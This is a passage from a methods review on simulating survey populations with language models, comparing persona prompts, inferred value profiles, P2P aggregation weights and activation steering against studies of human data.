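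Suchecki and Florès provide the most direct test of what happens to the caricature. They built 14,000 profiles from respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 in each of 28 countries. Each profile contained the person's country, nine facts such as age, education and health, and their answers to 21 questions based on Schwartz's theory of values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions as each person.

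They next measured how much of the variation in answers each part of the profile could predict, for the models and for the real people. All figures in the table are percentages of the variation in human answers, so the columns are comparable.

| Part of the profile | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 6% | 9% | 4% |
| Nine life facts | 6% | 22% | 8% |
| 21 values | 7% | 31% | 35% |
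| Whole profile | 19% | 62% | 47% |

Real people's values predict slightly more about their attitudes than their country or circumstances do, but the models exaggerate the link between values and attitudes more than fourfold. GPT-5-mini gives facts about people's lives almost the weight that real answers warrant, but it gives values nearly five times the weight they warrant. Naming people's values shifted the caricature to those values, which account for most of it in GPT-5-mini.

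The exaggeration is strongest when a value's wording is close to the question. On whether government should reduce income differences, the value of equal treatment accounts for 67% of what the profile predicts in GPT-5-mini's answers, compared with 14% among real people, for whom country matters far more. On whether children should learn obedience, the profile produces more variation in either model's answers than there is in total among the human answers. The models can therefore spread profiles too far apart while leaving too little disagreement among people with the same profile, so their overall range of answers is not always too narrow.

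One might try leaving out the values closest to the question. Suchecki and Florès withheld the three most influential attributes for each question from GPT-5-mini, and the variation due to the profile fell by about half. When they withheld only the most influential attribute, the second-ranked one took its place for 13 of the 15 questions. Using more distant attributes would probably make the caricatures milder, but the model will rely on the closest substitute available.

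This is strong evidence that value labels are not safe, but it doesn't settle whether they are worse than group labels. The values always came immediately before the question in the prompt, so some of their influence may come from that position. Every profile also contained both kinds of attribute, so this study, like P2P's, did not test each kind separately.

Some caricature may even be useful for P2P. If its profiles include people who distrust scientists too much and others who trust them too much, the right mixture can match a moderate population. The mixture would still misrepresent how attitudes go together in one person, so an individual P2P profile is not a reliable portrait of a type of citizen.

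### The data each approach needs

Argyle's method requires a survey that records many facts about each respondent, and it sends those facts to a model. This is easy with US election surveys but may be impossible with patients or asylum seekers, and removing names offers limited protection when a profile combines ten or more facts. Interviews take much more time and money. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for a two-hour interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. PERSONA uses public census records, which is cheaper, but the census doesn't record opinions, so the profile's attitudes must come from another source.

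Researchers who describe people by their demographics still have to choose attributes, such as whether to include religion, income or party. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) includes the amount of demographic information among four decisions to test for their effect on silicon samples. The others are the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, and the method of sampling answer scales. Many studies also skip the group-by-group check that makes the approach attractive. *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviewed 63 persona studies and found that 43% aimed at an undifferentiated "general population", while only 35% explicitly discussed representativeness.

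A theory-based bank needs only a list of attributes to start, but to match a population, P2P also needs published totals for 85% of the survey's questions, including those used to tune the fit. The resulting weights apply only to that population. To learn how women over 65 differ from everyone else, a researcher has to obtain that group's totals and fit the weights again, whereas a demographic simulation can at least offer a guess without them.

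Wang and colleagues tested how much it matters whether profiles are written for the population being simulated. They took profiles written for the United States, refitted only the weights to Hong Kong's answers in the World Values Survey, and got a lower average error than with profiles written for Hong Kong. The American set was more varied, which they think explains the result. But the Hong Kong profiles did better more often on questions where the two populations really differed. Researchers would most want a separate simulation of Hong Kong for those questions, so the result supports using local facts alongside a varied set of profiles.

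## The case for inferring attributes from people's preferences

The methods described so far give a model a description of a person and ask it for that person's answers. Psychologists and economists usually work in the opposite direction. They can't observe someone's neuroticism or appetite for risk, so they treat it as latent (hidden) and estimate it from what the person says or does. In a personality questionnaire, respondents rate how well dozens of statements describe them, and the score for each trait summarises their answers. The Big Five scales came out of this kind of work, in which psychologists studied which descriptions of people tend to go together.

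Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference, a theory Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. If a shopper buys tea when she could have afforded coffee, economists infer that she prefers tea and that her other purchases will be consistent with that preference. Wang and colleagues took inspiration from this theory but use "revealed" only in a weak sense, assuming that preferences are latent and observable only through responses. Survey answers are statements rather than purchases, and P2P doesn't assume that respondents are rational or consistent.

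P2P goes the other way, from the attribute to the expressed preference. The direction determines how sure anyone can be about the attribute.

### Setting an attribute and estimating one

A researcher sets an attribute a by writing it into the prompt, then observes the model's answer y. Repeating this many times gives her an estimate of P(y | a), the probability of each answer given that attribute.

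To infer an attribute, she observes y and estimates P(a | y) using Bayes' rule:

P(a | y) = P(y | a) × P(a) / Σ P(y | a′) × P(a′)

P(a) is how likely she thought the attribute was before she saw the answer, and the sum runs over every attribute a′ she is considering.

In an invented example, a researcher wants to know whether a survey respondent opposes gene editing because of high religiosity or distrust of science. She initially considers the two equally likely, and she expects 80% of highly religious people and 70% of people who distrust science to oppose gene editing. The probability of high religiosity is then 0.8 × 0.5 divided by (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5), which is 0.53. The probability of distrust of science is 0.47, so the respondent's answer barely helps her distinguish between the two.

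More answers of the same kind would raise her confidence slowly. If every question had these likelihoods, and the answers were otherwise unrelated, she would need 23 answers pointing the same way to be 95% sure. A question that separates the two groups more sharply helps much more. Suppose she asks whether scientists report their results honestly, and expects 20% of religious people but 80% of distrustful people to say no. A single "no" raises the probability of distrust from 0.47 to 0.78.

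More answers cannot reveal an explanation that she never considered. If the respondent opposes gene editing because only the rich will be able to afford it, the formula will still divide all the probability between religion and distrust. This simple version also assumes that nobody is both religious and distrustful.

A researcher who sets an attribute herself needs no such calculation. If she writes "You pray every day and your faith guides your decisions", she knows the profile is religious because she made it so. But she doesn't yet know whether the faith is why the model opposes gene editing, and she has learned nothing about the real respondent.

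She could combine the two directions by running each profile many times and using the results as her likelihoods. This would be risky, because Suchecki and Florès found that models greatly exaggerate how well people's values predict their attitudes. If the model opposed gene editing in 95% of runs as a religious person and in 55% as a distrustful one, the same answer would give religiosity a probability of 0.63, making her more confident without any more evidence about the respondent.

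### Why start with what people choose?

Despite this ambiguity, inferring attributes from people's preferences is useful because it can uncover factors that no theory lists. An attribute bank can only contain attributes written by its authors or generated by a model. Inferring attributes means starting from a case where two people chose differently and looking for something that would explain the difference.

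An inferred attribute can also be tested against the person's later choices. If a researcher concludes from ten of a person's choices that he dislikes bad language, she can use that to predict his next ten and count her mistakes. P2P's profiles describe invented people, so there are no later choices to test them against.

The drawback is that inferring a person's attributes requires several answers from that person, linked by an identifier. Published survey totals are enough for P2P, but they don't show which answers came from the same respondent.

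### Value profiles

Language models let researchers write an inferred attribute in ordinary words. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test of this approach. A value profile is a short description of the values that seem to underlie someone's past judgements, such as "High tolerance for offensive language".

One model, the encoder, reads some of a person's ratings and writes a profile of that person. A second model, the decoder, reads the profile and a new item and gives a probability for each rating the person might choose. The profile is therefore an inferred attribute that steers the decoder.

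In the main version, the encoder was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and the decoder was a small open model, Gemma 2 9B. Sorensen and colleagues fine-tuned the decoder on half of the raters and tested it on the other half, using only ratings that the encoder had not read. They left the encoder untrained, partly because two models trained together might have developed a code that predicted ratings well but made the profiles unreadable to people.

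To compare descriptions of a rater, the team measured how much each one reduced the decoder's loss. The loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the decoder gave to the rating the person actually chose. The usable information in a description is:

information = loss with no description − loss with the description

Suppose the decoder's loss is 1.00 with no description, 0.80 when it is given the rater's past ratings, and 0.85 when it is given a profile based on those ratings. The past ratings reduce the loss by 0.20 and the profile reduces it by 0.15, so the profile preserves 75% of the information in the ratings.

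The real profiles preserved over 70% on each of the four large datasets, which cover political opinions, hate speech, toxicity in chatbot conversations, and moral judgements. This is impressive for a short text, although the moral dataset is a weaker test than the others. It uses GPT-4's catalogue of values from *Value Kaleidoscope*, with each entry treated as a separate "rater". Inferring a value from judgements that GPT-4 generated for that value is easier than inferring a person's motivations. Results on two smaller datasets were noisier.

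Demographic profiles added little on hate speech and toxicity, but on political opinions they carried more information than value profiles because they included the rater's political affiliation. This exception complicates the case for inferring attributes, because the political dataset is OpinionQA, the collection of Pew surveys also used for P2P's main test. In general, the decoder did best with both the demographics and the value profile.

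Sorensen and colleagues also asked how many profiles are needed to represent a population. They took 100 candidate profiles, had the decoder predict ratings under each, and searched for the sets of two, four and eight that fit best when each rater was assigned one profile from the set. Two profiles preserved 51% of the information for political opinions and 60% for toxicity. Eight profiles did roughly as well as giving each rater their own.

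The political clusters largely matched people's ideology, although neither the encoder nor the search had any demographic data. One cluster consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives and another mostly of liberals. Grouping people into four of these clusters predicted their ratings better than grouping them by stated ideology. The comparison somewhat favours the clusters, because the method assigns people to them by their answers to similar questions.

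On toxicity, the clusters had nearly the same demographic makeup. They separated people who tolerate offensive language from people who react strongly to it, and the four-cluster version also identified people for whom context and intent matter. This is the best evidence in the study that inference can find differences that a demographic profile would miss.

The decoder's predictions clearly depend on what the profiles mean, rather than on something else in the text. To test this, the team took pairs of profiles that led to very different predictions and asked a Gemini model to match each profile with its prediction. When the item was refusing a vaccine, for example, the decoder gave a 92% probability to "moral" under a profile that stressed individual liberty, and a 94% probability to "immoral" under one that stressed the collective good. Gemini matched 80% to 96% of pairs correctly, depending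 on the dataset, against 50% for guessing. The pairs were the easiest available, and no human took the test.

Simulated populations of value profiles were less successful. Each had 100 profiles and was used to predict which items people would disagree about. The predictions accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in actual agreement, but the actual agreement figures were also unreliable because each item had only about five raters.

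Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge the problem in the gene-editing example, which is that several sets of values may fit the same ratings and the encoder may pick one arbitrarily. A profile that wrongly calls a secular sceptic religious will predict his answers well until a question comes up on which he and a religious person would differ. He could read the profile and correct it, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest giving people that option. They also note that some people will not want a system to infer their values at all.

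### Principles from pairs of texts

Chatbot developers collect a lot of data in which someone reads two replies and picks the better one. These choices are closer to revealed preferences than survey answers are, although picking the worse reply usually has no consequences for the person.

In constitutional AI, a model judges such replies according to a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse the process, starting from the judgements and looking for principles that would reproduce them. If p₀ stands for people's original choices and p(c) for the choices a model makes under constitution c, the task is to find:

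the c that maximises agreement(p₀, p(c)), with at most n principles in c

Their procedure first shows a model each pair of texts along with the person's choice and asks it for principles that would explain the choice. An algorithm groups near-duplicate principles and keeps one from each group. The model then applies every remaining principle to every pair, voting for the first text, the second text or "not relevant". The procedure drops principles that apply to less than 10% of the pairs or that don't help reproduce the choices. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones, and the top n become the constitution.

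As a first check, Findeis and colleagues made up 30 pairs from three rules, such as preferring cats to dogs. The resulting constitutions often came close to the original rules.

Real preferences are harder to test, because a model usually agrees with most people before it reads any principles. On AlpacaEval, a standard set of human choices, constitutions roughly matched the model's default judgement, which left little room for improvement. The team therefore reversed every choice. GPT-4o extracted principles from 65 reversed pairs and judged 65 new ones. Its agreement with the reversed choices rose from 27% without the principles to 66% with them. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles, so a correct and readable attribute is of little use if the model doesn't follow it.

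The evidence for individuals is more limited. The procedure generated three principles for each of two users, based on 9 choices by one and 12 by the other. Each set improved predictions of that user's choices but not the other user's. There was too little data to hold any choices back for testing, so the principles may only summarise the choices they were fitted to.

The same problem affects a study of two groups born in different regions. Judging by the principles, one group seemed to like a particular model for its concise replies, while the other wanted more detail. Findeis and colleagues warn that several explanations may fit such data, and that someone could pick the one that supports a prejudice.

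The procedure is more persuasive as a way of finding attributes that nobody had listed, such as a preference for numbered lists, which is not in the Big Five or Schwartz's circle. The team generated 400 candidate principles, picked out those that looked like biases and tested them on about 13,000 choices. When one reply used numbered lists more than the other, people preferred it in 73% of AlpacaEval pairs and 72% of pairs in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people from many countries. They favoured neutrality over information in 58% of relevant pairs in PRISM but only 41% in Chatbot Arena, where users compare anonymous chatbots.

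None of this shows that the people who made the choices had these principles in mind. They may have preferred the replies with lists because those replies were also better organised or more complete. This matters for a set of control handles because a profile containing "You like numbered lists" will steer the model towards lists whether or not people care about them.

### Predictors without names

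Most systems that learn people's preferences from their choices don't describe those preferences in words. A reward model, the usual tool for training chatbots, takes a text and returns a single number that estimates how much people would like it. Other systems learn a vector for each user, a list of perhaps a hundred numbers adjusted until they predict the user's past choices. One of these numbers may well track something like religiosity, but it has no label, so the user can't dispute it and a researcher can't copy it into a profile.

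Summarising people's preferences as named attributes loses some accuracy. In the value-profile study, a rater's past ratings predicted new ones better than the profile that summarised them. Findeis and colleagues found that their constitutions beat a fine-tuned reward model when data were scarce, but they expect that a reward model with far more data could do better. Someone building a film recommender has little reason to give up accuracy for readable attributes, but the trade makes sense for a social scientist who wants to know why people disagree.

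### Scoring the answers instead of the person

It is also possible to set the attributes of the person and infer those of the answers. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, call their version few-shot comparative regression. The user supplies a target profile, such as care 1.0 and authority 0.2 on scales from 0 to 1. A model scores each available response on the same attributes, and a formula selects the response closest to the target:

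distance = √ Σ (scoreₖ − targetₖ)²

In a hypothetical case, response A scores 0.8 for care and 0.7 for authority, while response B scores 0.5 and 0.3. Their distances from the target are 0.54 for A and 0.51 for B, so the formula selects B. A shows more care, but also far more deference to authority than the user wants. If the target had included only care, the formula would have selected A.

The "few-shot" part is five scored examples, chosen for their similarity to the current question, that together cover every level of the scale. "Comparative" means the model scores all the responses side by side, one attribute at a time, and writes a reason before each score. In the better version, the model does this five times and the method averages the scores.

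Adams and colleagues adapted two existing datasets as tests. The Moral Integrity Corpus (MIC) contains chatbot replies to moral questions, which crowdworkers labelled using a version of Moral Foundations Theory that includes liberty as a sixth concern. HelpSteer2 contains pairs of replies rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A choice counts as correct if the chosen reply's human labels are the closest to the target.

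The main competing method in the experiment works more like P2P. It describes the target profile in the prompt and asks the model to choose. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, averaged over a random sample of targets. Guessing would get about half right.

| Dataset and model | Profile in the prompt | Scores and distance |
|---|---|---|
| MIC, Llama 3B | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| MIC, Llama 70B | 54.8% | 58.9% |
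| HelpSteer2, Llama 3B | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama 70B | 57.2% | 68.4% |

Scoring performs best in every comparison, but only the last result is far above chance. Kaleido, the model that scores values for relevance and direction, did only slightly better than chance when the team adapted it to the task.

One reason for the gap is that a model with the profile in its prompt still tends to pick replies it would rate as good. It did especially badly when the target was low on every attribute. This bias has less effect in the scoring method because the model doesn't choose the reply. Worked examples didn't reliably improve the prompted model, which suggests that the scoring method's advantage doesn't come from the examples alone.

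P2P may have the same problem, but the remedy is difficult to apply there because it is hard to say how much care the survey option "a little" shows, unlike a paragraph of moral advice, which can show more or less care.

The tests also don't use targets taken from real people. Adams and colleagues drew theirs from all possible combinations of levels (117,649 for the six moral concerns), many of which may describe nobody. The results show how well a model can reproduce crowdworkers' labels and use them to hit a target, but not whether a person with that profile would choose the same reply. Testing that would require inferring the target from a person's earlier choices and checking it against later ones, as in the value-profile study.

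### Where P2P infers

P2P sets the attributes in its profiles, but inference enters at two other points.

The first is the attribute learner's guess, from the wording of the questions, at what will affect the answers. Given a question about gene editing, it might well propose religious affiliation and trust in science. In terms of Bayes' rule, this guess produces the list of candidates in the sum but doesn't determine which candidate is right for any person. The list will probably omit factors that the wording doesn't suggest to the model, and inference from choices can fill that gap.

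The second point comes after the agents have answered, when P2P fits its aggregation weights to human results. Let rᵢₖ be the share of people who chose option k of question i, and let dⱼᵢₖ be 1 if agent j chose that option and 0 if it didn't. P2P looks for weights wⱼ that make the following as small as possible, apart from penalty terms that keep the weights in check:

Σ (rᵢₖ − Σ wⱼ × dⱼᵢₖ)²

P2P does inference in the sense that it starts with human answers and estimates from them how much of each ready-made agent to put in the mixture. It never estimates the religiosity of a person or a population.

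### Why a weight of 0.1 is not 10% of the population

In a demographic simulation, the weights are population shares from a census, so a weight of 0.1 on an agent with a devout rural profile would mean that a tenth of the population is devout and rural. The same weight in P2P does not imply this.

P2P's regression, however, uses only a column of ones and zeros for the options that the agent picked, not the agent's profile. If someone changed the profile to describe an atheist in Chicago but kept the same answers, the weight would still be 0.1. The real people behind that weight might be secular and distrustful of science, as long as they answer these questions much as the agent does. Other mixtures of agents may fit equally well.

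Wang and colleagues showed this in simulations. They built an artificial population from 30% of the agents in a pool, gave each member a known weight, and used the regression to identify the members. With many questions per agent in the pool, the regression identified most of the members, including some with small weights. With fewer questions per agent, it identified fewer members, but its predictions for held-out questions were only slightly worse.

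They then removed every true member from the pool, so the regression could give weight only to agents who were not in the population. With only ten of these substitutes, it still accounted for 93% of the variation in the held-out answers, and with larger pools it reached 99%. The test was easier than a real survey because the substitutes and the true members were random draws from the same set of profiles. But it shows that an accurate prediction is not evidence that the weights identify the right people.

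Some of the weights can't be population shares. The regression allows negative weights, which subtract an agent's answers from the total. In the Hong Kong experiment, the profiles described Americans, so a weight of 0.1 on a devout rural American doesn't mean that a tenth of Hong Kong's population fits that profile.

The oddest case is an imaginary respondent who picks options at random. Wang and colleagues added one to the pool when they fitted P2P to 22 subgroups of Americans, and it received an average weight of 0.37 to 0.41. It is useful because it offsets the agents' tendency to agree with each other too much, not because two-fifths of Americans answer surveys at random. If the agents split 90 to 10 on a yes-or-no question and real people split 70 to 30, giving half the weight to random answers makes the two splits match.

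Wang and colleagues describe their aim as "representation learning rather than psychological recovery". The weights could approximate population shares if the pool contained an accurate copy of every type of person and the survey had enough questions to tell them apart. The first condition is unlikely to hold because models exaggerate the link between people's values and their attitudes. A researcher who wants to know how many people are devout and rural needs survey data on people's religion and where they live.

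## Does a named attribute change the answers it should?

A researcher who writes "You dislike taking risks" into a profile still has to test whether the model answers as a cautious person would. Several studies have tested such attributes, but what counts as successful steering differs between them, so this section separates four tests.

### Movement, direction, selectivity and behaviour

The least demanding test, movement, is whether the answers change when she adds the line. They should change more than they would after a rewording that keeps the prompt's meaning, because a model's answers also vary with phrasing.

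Direction refers to whether the answers change as theory predicts. For example, a cautious respondent should be keener on insurance and less willing to invest her pension in shares.

An attribute is selective if naming it leaves unrelated answers unchanged. If a line about risk aversion also makes the model's answers more hostile to immigration, the line controls something broader than risk aversion.

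Behaviour asks whether the model also chooses cautiously when it has a decision to make, for instance between two bets.

A model's answers can change in the expected direction and still mean very little, because the question may nearly restate the profile. If the profile describes the model as outgoing and the model then answers that it is talkative, it may only be repeating the profile. Human personality questionnaires avoid this problem because nobody tells respondents their scores before they start.

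Researchers can detect such circularity by varying how closely the questions relate to the attribute. After "You are outgoing", they could ask whether the respondent enjoys parties, would rather work in sales or accounting, and supports higher taxes. An attribute that steers well should shift the answer about parties a lot, the answer about jobs less, and the answer about taxes almost not at all. If only the answer about parties shifts, the model is probably paraphrasing the profile, and if all three shift a lot, it is caricaturing an outgoing person.

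Another safeguard is to test a prediction that follows from the theory but not from the prompt's wording, such as whether a prompt about power lowers universalism scores.

### How far a prompt can move a model

Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) proposed a standard measure of how far a prompt moves a model's answers in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*. They used short statements that Anthropic had labelled by trait, such as "It's important to do a thorough job in your work" for conscientiousness. They put some of these into the system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before the user's message) as principles to live by, and asked the model to answer yes or no to whether it would say other statements about the same trait. The number of statements in the prompt, k, is the steering budget, meaning how much effort the researcher puts into steering.

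For steering towards the positive end of a trait, their steerability index is:

index = [W(p, p⁺) − W(pₖ, p⁺)] / W(p⁺, p⁻)

Here p describes the model's answers without steering, pₖ describes them with k statements in the prompt, and p⁺ and p⁻ are the most positive and most negative results possible. W is the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. A second index measures steering toward the negative end in the same way.

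As a simplified example, suppose 80% of a model's answers are agreeable at first. A friendly statement raises this to 90%, so the distance from the top falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and the index is 0.1. A hostile statement lowers it to 30%, so the distance from the bottom falls from 0.8 to 0.3 and the index is 0.5.

The model looks five times as steerable downwards as upwards, but its upward score could never have exceeded 0.2. The index divides by the full range of the scale instead of by how far the model could still move in that direction, so a low score can mean either that the model was hard to steer or that it started near the end of the scale.

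With a single statement in the prompt, Llama 3 8B moved by an average of 0.22 towards the positive end of a trait and 0.56 towards the negative end, while IBM's Granite 7B moved by only 0.05 and 0.16. Miehling and colleagues conclude that models resist steering in some directions. But some of the asymmetry must arise because assistants that already start near the agreeable, open-minded end have less room to move towards it. Granite's low scores in both directions are better evidence of resistance.

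More statements usually moved the answers further, though the effect levelled off sooner in the more capable models. In a few cases, extra statements reduced the effect. Miehling and colleagues suggest this may be because a long list of principles resembles many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that some developers train their models to resist.

The benchmark tests well whether answers change, and in a basic way whether they change in the right direction, but it is exposed to the circularity problem. The steering and test statements are separate but describe the same trait, so a model that has just read that it keeps things organised can easily infer that it should deny being haphazard. Each statement is also labelled for only one trait, so the benchmark can't show how steering affected the others.

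Free text is a somewhat harder test because the model has to express the attribute instead of agreeing with it. In Abbo and Belpaeme's dialogues, naming self-direction brought the value into 550 of the 690 conversations that had lacked it, compared with 175 under the neutral prompt. When conformity was named, it remained absent from 438 of the 751 conversations that had lacked it. The starting point mattered here too. The neutral prompt already scored 0.81 for universalism, and naming the value raised that only to 0.93.

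Even so, the prompt contained the name of the value that the classifier was meant to detect. A model can probably raise its score for tradition just by writing about traditions.

### Moral profiles in Norway

*Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) is a small Norwegian study that includes both a circular prompt and a less circular one. Six open models answered a 30-item questionnaire about the five moral foundations, each scored from 6 to 36. The comparison group was 1,282 Norwegians.

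The team first checked whether the models were answering the questions at all. The questionnaire has two control items with obvious answers. In the team's version of this check, 92% of the Norwegians passed, but three of the six models failed. Those three models' average scores still looked quite human, because flat answers near the middle of the scale are close to the Norwegian averages.

For the three models that passed, Andersen and Dichas wrote one persona who cares most about protecting the vulnerable and treating everyone fairly, and another who cares most about loyalty, institutions and tradition. They added up how much the two personas' scores differed on the matching foundations, out of a possible 60 points. The totals were 32.6, 21.9 and 20.0. These are large effects, but the persona descriptions nearly state the answers, and Andersen and Dichas use this test only to check that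 the models respond to a persona.

Their main persona describes an adult Norwegian from a survey panel who grew up in a Nordic welfare state, and it names none of the foundations. They measured its effect with the squared Mahalanobis distance between the model and the human average. On a single scale, this is the gap in standard deviations, squared. With several scales, it also allows for the correlations between them. The persona reduced this distance by 44% for Google's Gemma 4, 62% for Qwen3-14B and 77% for Qwen3-8B.

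That may reflect knowledge of Norwegian morality, or it may reflect the persona's wording, which describes the respondent's moral outlook as moderate and typical of Norwegians. Without a persona, Gemma scored about 33 for care and fairness, against a Norwegian average of about 27. The middle of the scale is 21, so any instruction to be moderate would bring those scores closer to the Norwegian ones. Testing an equally moderate Brazilian persona would help to separate the two explanations.

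The persona also changed whether one model answered sensibly. With the answer scale reversed, Qwen3-8B passed the attention check with a probability of about 30% without a persona and about 98% with the Norwegian one. Without a persona, the model had no stable moral profile to shift, which undermines any measure of steering that starts from an unsteered baseline.

### Liberal and conservative voices

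Ideology allows a clearer test of whether steering moves text in the right direction, because researchers can compare the steered text with what real liberals and conservatives write. In *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?*, He, Guo and colleagues (2024) had 36 models write tweets about COVID-19 policy and abortion, either with no assigned viewpoint or as a liberal or conservative. They generated 2,000 tweets per topic from ten prompt wordings.

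Classifiers then estimated the mix of emotions and moral foundations in the models' tweets and in tweets by real liberals and conservatives. The alignment score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance between two such mixes, so identical mixes score 1. For comparison, the team also measured how well the real liberals' tweets matched the real conservatives' tweets.

Models with only basic training responded in nearly the same way to the liberal and conservative prompts, while most models further trained as assistants responded differently to each. On COVID-19, the emotional tone of responses from 8 of these 12 assistants also moved closer to that of the group they were imitating.

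But they generally moved closer to the other group as well. After conservative steering, all 12 still resembled liberals more than conservatives, and their liberal lean barely changed. Even when writing as conservatives, nearly all sounded less like conservatives than real liberals did.

The detailed results suggest why. On mask mandates, GPT-3.5 and a Llama 2 model normally wrote with far less anger and disgust than people do, and far more optimism. The conservative prompt added some negative emotion. Real tweets from both sides contain plenty of it, so the match with both improved. He et al. think this change also shows that the models associate conservatives with negative feelings.

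The comparison with liberals shows that much of the effect was a general shift towards angrier, more realistic tweets. A researcher who checked only the match with conservatives would have missed this and reported a success. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may not share the liberal lean, but the same comparison would be useful for them too.

The classifiers are a weakness. The team argues that classification errors matter less because each classifier labels both sets of tweets, but this holds only if the classifier makes similar errors on human and generated text.

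### Prompts compared with activation steering

A prompt is not the only way to set an attribute. At each layer, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called its activation. To build a steering vector v, a researcher can run the model on texts that show a trait and on texts that lack it, then subtract one average activation from the other:

v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

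While the model is answering, software replaces the activation h at one or more layers with:

h′ = h + αv

The coefficient α sets the strength, and a negative value should push towards the opposite of the trait.

A steering vector's strength can be set numerically, whereas a prompt relies on words such as "slightly" or "strongly". It also adds no text, so the model can't simply repeat a description of the trait. But the vector may still favour words associated with the trait, so some circularity may remain. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so outside researchers can't use it on most commercial models.

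In the broadest comparison, *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) steered four open models towards emotions and Big Five traits with prompts, vectors and two kinds of fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of the target, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse examples. The table gives selected results for emotions in Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o judged whether the model's open-ended text showed the intended emotion. For the self-report, the model answered a multiple-choice question about how it felt.

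| Method | Text shows the emotion | Correct self-report | Fluency (1 to 5) | Coherence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 74.6% | 100% | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Strong instruction with examples | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Vector in two middle layers | 74.6% | 98.6% | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Moderate vector in all layers | 72.7% | 1.7% | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Strong vector in all layers | 92.4% | 33.8% | 2.4 | 1.7 |
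| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| DPO | 57.8% | 34.0% | 4.5 | 3.8 |

Prompting works best overall. A strong steering vector can produce more emotional text, but that text is barely coherent. A well-placed vector does about as well as a one-line instruction, but it requires a search for the right layers and strength, which a prompt doesn't. In a study, human annotators ranked the methods similarly, so the result does not depend only on GPT-4o's judgement.

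With the moderate vector applied in all layers, the model's writing showed the intended emotion almost three-quarters of the time, yet the model almost never picked that emotion when asked how it felt. Multiple-choice answers can therefore fail to reflect an effect that is plain in the text.

Vectors gave smoother control over intensity than prompts did. Stronger wording in a prompt made the tone more intense, but it barely affected the words the model chose in tests of memory and word completion. Profiles that describe low, medium and high levels of an attribute may therefore not produce three distinct sets of answers, even if the descriptions are easy to tell apart.

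Andersen and Dichas compared the two methods on the same questionnaire, and vectors did much worse. They made each vector from one pair of sentences and added it at layer 15. These are the scores for Gemma 4 with the answer scale in its normal order. "Individual" means care and fairness, and "group" means loyalty, authority and purity (their name for sanctity).

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Distance from Norwegians |
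|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 | 5.42 |
| Loyalty vector | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 | 5.67 |
| Loyalty vector, reversed | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 | 1.87 |
| Individual vector | 28.6 | 32.9 | 30.7 | 30.5 | 31.6 | 8.34 |
| Group vector | 17.1 | 22.9 | 22.1 | 21.5 | 23.2 | 8.65 |
| Norwegian average | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 20.0 | |

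The vectors often changed the scores, but rarely in the intended direction. The vector for care and fairness lowered both and raised the other three foundations. The vector for the group foundations lowered all of them slightly. Reversing the loyalty vector raised loyalty by a point instead of lowering it. The two Qwen models did even worse, giving nearly the same score to every foundation under the loyalty vector.

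The reversed loyalty vector, which was meant to push Gemma towards betrayal, also brought it much closer to the Norwegian average. This is no reason to think Norwegians are disloyal, so a closer match to a population is not evidence that an attribute worked as intended. The same applies to profiles in prompts.

The experiment is too limited to count against activation steering in general. A single pair of sentences differs in many ways besides the intended one. The team chose the strength by testing NorMistral-7B, one of the models that failed the attention check, and didn't search for a better layer. Banayeeanzade and colleagues built their vectors from much larger datasets and did search for a better layer, and their results are far better. The study still shows that activation steering can go badly wrong when a researcher uses it off the shelf.

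In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025), the prompt completely overrode the steering vector when the two pushed toward different answers. Frising and Balcells had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano, which gave every character five trait scores and a written self-description. They then used those descriptions as prompts, recorded the activations, and fitted a line for each trait that predicted its score from the activations. The direction of that line was the trait's steering vector.

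To test the extraversion vector, the researchers asked the model to choose the five statements that suited it best from five introverted and five extraverted ones. With no description in the prompt, changing the vector's strength, α, moved the choices from one extreme to the other. When the prompt described an extravert, the vector had no visible effect at any strength that left the text coherent. It also had little effect on open-ended answers, though the researchers judged those only by reading them.

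One possible reason is that they added the vector only at the last token of the prompt. A description occupies many tokens, and the model can attend to all of them throughout its answer. A vector added at every token might perform better relative to a description.

For profiles like P2P's, these results favour prompting. A researcher who wants to make an existing profile slightly more extraverted should rewrite its sentence about extraversion before trying to add a vector. She should still check that the new wording has the intended effect, because wording doesn't give her direct control over the strength of the trait.

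### Attributes that move together

Vectors are more useful for studying why attributes affect answers. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for the five moral foundations inside 14 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Half were base models and half were versions trained to follow instructions.

The vector for each moral foundation is the average activation on short descriptions of its violations, minus the average for violations of the other foundations or for breaches of social convention. Subtracting the average for breaches of social convention helps to rule out a vector that only represents bad behaviour in general.

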